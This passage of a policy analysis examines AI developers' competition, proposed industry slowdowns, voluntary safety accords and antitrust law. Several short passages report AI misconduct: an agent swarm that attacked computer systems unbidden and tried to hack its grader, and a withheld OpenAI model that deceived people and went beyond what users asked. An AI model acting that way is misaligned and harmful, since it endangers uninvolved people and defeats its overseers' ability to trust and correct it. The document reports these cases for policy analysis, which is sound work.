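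In February 2026 Anthropic went further and dropped its 2023 commitment to pause training unilaterally if its models became more capable than its safety measures could handle. Anthropic said that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. According to *Time*, Anthropic kept a narrower promise to delay development if it was leading the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant.

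The narrower promise fits Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which a firm that slows down alone can reduce the danger only while it is ahead. One would also expect it from a company that found an expensive promise inconvenient as its sales grew, which is the explanation critics preferred. In November 2026 a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company", and the organisers cited the February decision among their reasons.

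### Amodei's proposal and the replies

Seven months after that decision, Amodei proposed that the whole industry slow down. He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading them. Amodei feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He thought an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk.

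The third step of Amodei's plan, after outside evaluators and common limits for companies in democratic countries, was for governments to seek agreements with authoritarian countries. According to ABC News, these agreements could have several levels, and Amodei thought a ban on obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest to agree on. He expected agreement on testing models before release to be harder, and on a speed limit for AI that improves itself to be harder still.

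Musk's entire endorsement was "Dario is right" (Grech, 2026, *Dario Is Right*). Two days later President Trump called the idea a "sick conspiracy". By 17 September, Grech wrote, neither Altman nor Musk had publicly defended the position they had endorsed.

Amodei's proposal and the February decision together fit a stag hunt, because Anthropic would not promise to stop alone but said it would slow down if others did. OpenAI's decision to follow Anthropic on evaluators also fits the race to the top, since a company with few rivals can easily look worse when compared with one of them. Both explanations rely on statements that companies can make with little sacrifice. Working with evaluators requires a developer to spend some money and give up some secrecy, but does not by itself slow its research.

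Karpf believes Amodei is sincere but thinks his commercial ambitions come first. He argues that each proposal would benefit Anthropic, which could revise any that got in its way. He is particularly doubtful about the evaluators. Bank supervisors' power comes from the law, whereas a developer could dismiss its evaluators. Anthropic was advertising entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators earned much less, the best would leave to work for the companies they were checking, and if the companies matched those salaries, the evaluators would depend on the companies for their income. Karpf compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron.

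This objection affects the main practical use of evaluators in the models of joint slowdowns, which is to tell each developer quickly whether its rivals are keeping their word. Evaluators can do this only if developers believe them, and a developer has little reason to trust a report on a competitor if the competitor can dismiss the evaluator who wrote it.

The two leading start-ups then made different choices about selling shares to the public. ABC News reports that OpenAI put off its sale beyond 2026 while it continued its safety work. Anthropic went ahead in November. OpenAI's decision may show restraint, but companies also postpone share sales when they expect a better price later.

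Employees had asked for something more modest in July. *Pacing the Frontier* called on the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI research, which could be useful even if nobody agreed to slow down. John Schulman, a signatory and chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, added that he would like companies to start designing such tools before the government got involved.

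### The model that OpenAI withheld

On 28 September, 16 days after Amodei published his essay, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, explained that the model had shown high levels of deception (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). It had also gone beyond what people asked it to do without checking with them.

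OpenAI's decision to skip this release is the clearest recent case of a leading developer giving up a release without waiting for its rivals to do the same. It counts against the strongest version of the claim that competition leaves developers no choice, because OpenAI evidently had enough slack to skip the release.

OpenAI may have lost little by cancelling the model, however. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, notes that OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month and GPT-6 Sol and Luna the week before. It therefore had new products to sell while it fixed the problem, and it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. By the estimates in the table above, a developer loses about 16 percent of its share if it alone stands still for one month. A delay of a year, or one that began when OpenAI's best model was already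 old, would have been a much stronger test of its willingness to hold back a model.

Self-interest could also explain the decision. Businesses do not want a model that deceives them or uses their software without permission, so OpenAI might have lost customers by releasing the model. Competition similarly improved care in English hospitals after 2006, where patients wanted careful treatment. OpenAI also had to consider its reputation after the Hugging Face incident. A model that behaved well for paying customers but helped them attack strangers would be a harder test of responsible conduct, because fewer customers would object.

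A developer can still use a model that it withholds from the public. Jain said that OpenAI also wanted development to be safe inside the company, but the announcement was about release. If a developer uses a withheld model to speed up its research, its capabilities continue to grow while its rivals see a pause in its products.

### The White House accord

The next day, six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) signed voluntary commitments at the White House (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The document is called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, after President Trump's preferred name for AI in general. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

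The accord set no dates. Early in December the companies agreed some with a government task force, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| What each company has agreed to do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Give some of its own staff the job of checking that models are safe | End of December 2026 |
| Bring in an auditor from outside | End of December 2026 |
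| Publish a timetable for technical safety controls | End of December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls | End of January 2027 |
| Try to have a committee of independent directors check whether it is complying | End of January 2027 |

The commitments are still voluntary, and no date requires the auditors to finish their work.

A common deadline can help companies cooperate. If all six hire auditors in the same month, none bears a cost that its rivals avoid, and each can easily see whether the others have done it. Because the government organised the meeting, the companies also did not have to work out the terms among themselves, which gets harder as the number of firms grows.

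But six signatures are weak evidence that six companies can cooperate when doing so requires sacrifice. In Barrett's work on treaties, agreements attract many members mainly when they require little more than the members would do anyway. Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised to admit outside evaluators, and none of the commitments with set dates restricts how fast a company may develop AI. The signatories may also have hoped to avoid stricter laws, or to please an administration that had just rejected a slowdown. Nvidia's participation also suggests that the accord was not mainly about slowing down, since Nvidia earns more when developers buy more chips.

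The accord also does not cover Microsoft and Amazon, which sell their own models, or the Chinese developers. If the commitments became burdensome, the signatories would have the same problem with outsiders as the three leaders in the pause example.

### Why these episodes cannot show the effect of the number of firms

There were three leading developers throughout 2026, so these episodes can't show how developers respond when that number changes. The companies' conduct also varied while the number stayed the same. Anthropic dropped a promise to pause in February and proposed a joint slowdown in September. OpenAI launched three models in September and cancelled another before the month ended. Other causes must explain those differences, and possible ones include more capable models, the Hugging Face incident, growing public concern, pressure from the White House and plans to sell shares.

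Amodei's essay, OpenAI's decision and the accord came within 17 days of one another, and each may have influenced the next. Counting them as three independent tests would therefore exaggerate the evidence.

Comparing periods with different numbers of developers would not show how the number affects their conduct, because new companies did not appear at random. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because they thought it was not careful enough. If people start new companies when they think the existing ones are reckless, then more developers will coincide with more recklessness, even if the newcomers do nothing to cause it.

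The public also sees some kinds of conduct more than others. A cancelled launch makes the news, particularly if journalists already know the date, but the press probably won't report that a company shortened a test by two weeks because of a rival's announcement, or that managers quietly dropped a risky project.

Jiang, Levine and Lin's banking study suggests what better evidence would look like, because it relied on changes in state law that had little to do with how careful any particular bank was. A similar study of AI would need competitors that entered the market for reasons unrelated to how careful the existing developers were. It would also need a record of how long each developer tested each model, which the outside evaluators and auditors could collect. Even with only three leaders, researchers could then check whether a developer tests its models for less time when a rival has just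 released one.

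## The costs of fewer or allied developers, and what antitrust law allows

Even if better evidence showed that developers take more care when there are few of them or they cooperate, the public might still be worse off. The small numbers and quick detection of cheating that help firms keep a safety agreement also help them keep prices high. In Fonseca and Normann's experiment, groups of four firms that had been able to talk kept charging high prices after they no longer could. Those firms had talked about prices, but executives who meet only to discuss testing would still learn what their rivals plan to release and which of them keep their word.

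### A limit on computing power

Suppose three developers agree to limit the computing power each may buy, so that safety research can catch up. In the earlier Cournot example, suppose the limit holds each firm to 15 units, as a cartel would. The price then rises from 32.5 to 55, and each firm's profit rises from 506 to 675. Buyers lose 1,266 in total because they pay more and buy less, so they benefit only if the limit reduces their expected harm by more than that amount. The firms together gain 506 whether or not the limit prevents any harm, so their willingness to sign is not evidence that it would prevent harm.

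A narrower limit, covering only the training of new models, would look less like a cartel. Developers could use their spare chips to serve customers, and prices might even fall. But customers would wait longer for better models, and developers would save some of the billions they spend keeping up with one another. If the limit also applied to newcomers, it would tend to keep today's leaders in front. Karpf points out that Amodei wants to slow a race his own company is winning.

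Companies have misused this kind of cooperation before. In 1969 American carmakers settled a federal lawsuit that accused them of using joint research on pollution controls to delay installing the controls. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. A shared safety standard can likewise keep AI developers from doing more than it requires.

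Standards can also shut out new competitors. In 1980, American makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring recruited 230 people to join a fire-safety association and vote against approving plastic pipe. The proposal failed by four votes. The Supreme Court later upheld a verdict against one of the manufacturers, Allied Tube. But American law generally protects companies that lobby the government together, so developers who formed an alliance for safety could lawfully use it to oppose safety laws.

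### The case for more developers

The most serious worry about having few developers is the power it would give them. Suppose each developer's leaders have an independent 1 percent chance of trying to seize political power with their models, and a sole developer that tried would succeed half the time. The risk of a successful seizure is then 0.5 percent. With five developers, the chance that at least one tries is 4.9 percent, but the others could use comparable models to expose or resist the attempt. If that cuts the success rate to 5 percent, the risk falls to about 0.25 percent. If it cuts the rate only to 20 percent, the risk rises to about 1 percent. The case for more developers therefore depends partly on how well they could restrain one another.

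Rivals can also catch each other's mistakes. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, describes a 2025 exercise in which OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models. If each company's tests missed a certain flaw 30 percent of the time, and their misses were independent, both would miss it only 9 percent of the time. A monopolist could hire outside testers, but few of those testers would have built such a model.

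Having alternatives helps governments as well as customers. American regulators could shut the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in 1987 because other plants could supply electricity. If a country's hospitals and army depended on one developer's models, the government would find it very hard to suspend that developer.

Competition for staff may also encourage responsible conduct. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them. After a few recruits do so, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. This is a chief executive's account of his own company's influence, but the mechanism is plausible. It requires at least two employers. Europe's top antitrust enforcer also thinks competition makes AI less risky, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust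 Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

### The case for fewer developers

The race models provide the main argument for having fewer developers. In the earlier example based on Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, replacing three firms with one that had the same total resources cut the risk of catastrophe from 25 to 14.5 percent and delayed AGI by almost three years. Regulators would also have fewer companies to watch, thieves would have fewer places to steal model weights from, and fewer people could wrongly decide that a dangerous model was safe to release.

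Those benefits come from having fewer capable developers. A merger of the leaders might not reduce the number for long if their competitors are only months behind. A merger that left two developers could even increase the danger, since two is the most dangerous number in Polborn's model. The merged company would have more slack, but its managers might use it to make their own jobs easier or to speed up research.

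American law would also make such a merger difficult. Menlo Ventures estimates that OpenAI has 27% of the business market and Google has 21%, so merging their businesses would raise the Herfindahl index, a measure of market concentration, by 2 × 27 × 21, or 1,134 points. In a market this concentrated, American antitrust agencies presume that a merger is harmful if it raises the index by more than 100 points.

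### A single Western project

Some people would go further and combine all frontier development in the United States and its allies into one project. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation, examined the idea in *Should there be just one Western AGI project?* (2024). A single project would end the race between Western companies, but it might provoke China to race harder, and they thought the overall effect on racing was unclear. They were also unsure about security, because a government could guard one project more closely than several, but foreign spies would have more reason to attack it.

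They were more confident that a single project would concentrate power, because fewer people would control the most capable models and nobody else in the West would have anything comparable. This was the main reason they tentatively concluded that centralising was a bad idea. They thought making either arrangement safer would be more useful than pushing for a single project.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, took the opposite view in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He argued that no start-up could protect superintelligence from foreign spies, and said he would trust the American government's courts, elections and military chain of command over a private company's leaders. This is a fair criticism of company boards. But courts and voters can only restrain a project they know about, and a government that feared spies would keep much of the work secret. The government could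 also help several companies improve their security without merging them.

Supporters of a single project could reply that separate companies may check one another but offer little protection against a government that can give them all the same order.

### What American law condemns

Companies that want to cooperate without merging have to consider the Sherman Act of 1890, which prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Felstead explains that courts condemn some of these agreements *per se*, without considering any justification. These include agreements between rivals to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output. Courts judge most other agreements by the *rule of reason*, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

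A company that slows down on its own has made no agreement, so the law on agreements between competitors does not apply. Courts have also refused to treat rivals' similar behaviour as an agreement merely because each is watching the others. The silent cooperation that Ivaldi and colleagues describe is therefore mostly legal. Explicit agreements worked much better in experiments, but they are more likely to be illegal.

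In some industries, rivals have to agree on limits to have a product at all. Football teams, for example, must agree on how many players to field. For this reason the Supreme Court applied the rule of reason to American college sports in 1984, but still struck down the colleges' limits on televised games.

### Whether developers may agree to pause

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in *Coordinated pausing* (2023) that when one developer's model fails a test for dangerous abilities, that developer and its rivals should all stop work on similar models until they have dealt with the danger. They described four ways to arrange this, and Felstead assessed the legal risk of each.

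| Arrangement | What developers promise | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Nothing, though the public may press them to stop | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | A contract with one another to stop after a failed test | High, because a court might condemn it per se |
| Mutual auditor | Separate contracts with one auditor, who tells all of them when to stop | Lower, but one company's failed test still limits another's output |
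| Legal requirement | Nothing beyond obeying the law | None |

According to *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026), the central difficulty is that whatever makes a pause effective also helps to prove that an illegal agreement exists. Developers need to commit to the pause, notify one another, check that everyone has stopped and punish anyone who has not. A lawyer trying to prove a conspiracy would look for evidence of these same steps.

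Good intentions may not protect competitors who agree to limit competition. In 1978 an engineering society defended its ban on competitive bidding before the Supreme Court by arguing that competing on price would lead to dangerous work. The Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks judges might be more lenient about AI, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would mostly fall on people outside any transaction. But a company's lawyers also have to consider years of litigation and *treble damages*, which are three times the plaintiffs' proven losses. If 10 million subscribers had each lost $20, the damages would be $600 million.

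OpenAI's promise to help a careful rival finish building AGI raises a similar problem. OpenAI could decide alone to stop competing, but it could hardly assist the rival without the rival's consent, and that consent would make the arrangement an agreement.

Most other safety work carries much less legal risk. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, expects courts to allow most collaborations in which developers test each other's models, report accidents or share research. But he suspects that legal worries may be why the 2025 exercise covered only models already on sale. Developers would face more risk if they also shared release dates or planned prices.

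### Research ventures, guidelines and exemptions

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 already protects some joint work. Courts must judge joint research under the rule of reason, and companies that notify the government in advance can limit their liability to actual damages. The Act also covers organisations that write technical standards, but not the companies that take part in them. Felstead suggests exploring whether a mutual auditor could qualify as a standards body, but even if it did, the developers that obeyed it might still face antitrust liability.

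The Act does not protect agreements that restrict how members market or distribute their products, so it probably would not cover a pause. Felstead proposes a narrow amendment to cover pauses that respond to a specific danger and follow a transparent, time-limited and reviewable process. Such conditions would also help distinguish a genuine safety limit on computing power from a cartel.

Guidelines are easier to change than laws. In guidelines that applied from 2000 to 2024, American antitrust agencies promised that they would not normally challenge a collaboration if the companies had no more than 20 percent of the market between them, or if at least three independent research efforts could compete with their joint research. Two developers out of ten might meet the second condition, but the three leaders might not if they set up a joint laboratory, because there might be fewer than three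 comparable efforts outside it. The guidelines were therefore most lenient in crowded markets, where firms usually find it hardest to cooperate.

The agencies withdrew those guidelines in December 2024, but according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026), they are now working on an update. Guidelines only partly reassure companies, because customers and state governments can still sue.

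Congress could also grant an antitrust exemption. A 2015 law exempted companies that share information about cyberattacks, and the Law Reform Institute used it as a model for a draft bill on dangerous AI models. The draft that Felstead quotes would protect companies that exchange "information or assistance" to reduce a danger. That wording does not obviously cover agreements to stop work. Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, also support legislation to protect legitimate joint work on AI security.

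Exemptions can be hard to remove. In 1945, Congress exempted insurers from much of federal antitrust law where states regulated them, and it did not end the exemption for health insurers until 2021.

### How European law differs

The European Union also bans agreements that restrict competition, but in principle companies can defend any such agreement by showing that it meets four conditions. It must improve production or promote progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, restrict no more than necessary, and leave substantial competition in place. In 1999 the European Commission let nearly all of Europe's washing-machine makers agree to stop selling their least efficient models, partly because less pollution would benefit everyone. An American court would probably have been less willing to count that benefit in the agreement's favor.

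A pause by all the leading developers might fail the last condition because it would leave little competition to build better models. EU rules automatically allow some research ventures, but competitors generally qualify only if their combined market share is 25 percent or less, and agreements to limit output are usually excluded.

Constantin (2026) notes in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that developers have nobody in Europe to ask for a waiver. Companies there must normally judge for themselves whether an agreement meets the conditions, although the Commission can give informal guidance on new questions.

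### The dispute over a waiver

In his September essay, Amodei wrote that it would help if the American government mediated talks between developers, or at least enabled them. He thought the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" to do this. ABC News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) quotes this request and Altman's reply. Altman welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements but said OpenAI did not "need to wait for an anti-trust exemption or legislation" to begin.

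The two positions are compatible if Altman meant testing and outside evaluators, which carry little legal risk, and Amodei meant limits on speed. But OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, then said the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

On 18 September, four people who pay for chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. They allege that the companies agreed to slow down and that this reduced the value of the plaintiffs' subscriptions. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that they are seeking treble damages and a court order. Their evidence is public statements and press reports, and they describe an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public".

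The plaintiffs object to private agreements. They do not object to a company slowing down by itself (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*) or to companies asking the government for regulation (Fortune, 2026, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*). So in principle they accept two of Alaga and Schuett's four arrangements, voluntary pausing and a legal requirement.

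The plaintiffs may struggle to prove that the companies agreed to anything definite. "Dario is right" does not specify how much to slow down or for how long, and OpenAI launched two more models later that month. Even so, the lawsuit could discourage cooperation. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's request for a waiver as a sign that the companies knew they were coordinating, which gives executives a reason not to ask for permission. The plaintiffs could also cite a decision to withhold a model, such as OpenAI's ten days later, as evidence that the companies were carrying out a deal.

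American officials were suspicious of the companies' motives. In Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*, Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubts that developers are sincere when they ask for safety rules and an antitrust exemption at the same time. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the companies had sought a broad exemption to allow a coordinated slowdown, which is more than the narrow waiver in Amodei's essay. The administration called this "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to protect their businesses from competitors.

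*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption "a ruse", though it also suggests a way to organise safety talks. The suspicion is reasonable, given how companies have used such cooperation in the past. But a company that sincerely wanted to slow down would face the same legal problem, so we cannot infer a company's motives from the request alone.

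*Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption in that year's defence legislation at one stage of the negotiations. When the subscribers sued, they noted that Congress had enacted no such exemption.

For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel of antitrust experts whether a coordinated slowdown needed special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption, but many thought guidance from the agencies would help. One recalled "a long history of industry collaborations setting anticompetitive standards" in the name of safety. Another doubted, because of the 1978 engineers' case, that agencies should weigh safety against competition at all. This expert preferred guidance partly because the agencies could change it more easily than a law. A third argued that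 developers had shown they could not be trusted to protect the public and that the government should regulate them in advance. The Chamber chose the panel and did not publish a count of the answers, so they are more useful for their reasoning than as a survey.

Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also thinks existing law allows developers to do more joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests.

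### Comparing the alternatives

The main proposals would affect developers' slack, their ability to cooperate and the public's control over them in different ways.

| Proposal | Slack | Cooperation | Public oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exemption | More if firms compete less, but they need not spend it on safety | Makes binding promises and penalties possible | Weak, unless the law requires approval and publication |
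| Regulators' guidance | Little change | Helps with testing and research, but probably not with a pause | Moderate, since agencies can revise it and courts can still hear lawsuits |
| Government-run talks | Little change, unless firms agree to limits | Helps firms settle terms, but cannot bind those who stay away | Depends on whether officials publish what firms agree |
| Rule binding every firm | Each firm needs less, because its rivals bear the same cost | Less need for promises between firms | Strongest, if regulators can enforce it |

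Companies that join government-run talks may still be liable under antitrust law. In the 1930s, oil companies bought surplus petrol to support its price, and later argued that federal officials had known and approved. In 1940 the Supreme Court ruled that this was no defence. The Defense Production Act can protect companies that follow a voluntary agreement that the government has approved and supervised for national defence. Officials used it in 2020 to let companies coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. It is unclear whether the Act could cover an agreement to slow AI development, since governments normally use it to increase supply.

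A binding rule avoids the antitrust problem, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. It also works when firms don't trust each other, if they expect the government to enforce it. By November Amodei was asking for legislation, including "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement", in which AI develops its own successors without people. Felstead considers a law requiring pauses the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term.

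Such a rule could also reduce the number of developers, because the fixed cost of complying takes a larger share of a small company's profit. Large companies may therefore welcome rules that their smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. Congress could exempt small developers unless their models are as dangerous as those of the leading companies.

An American rule would also have limited effect on developers in other countries. The government could apply it to foreign models sold in the United States, but it could not easily stop people from using weights they had already downloaded.
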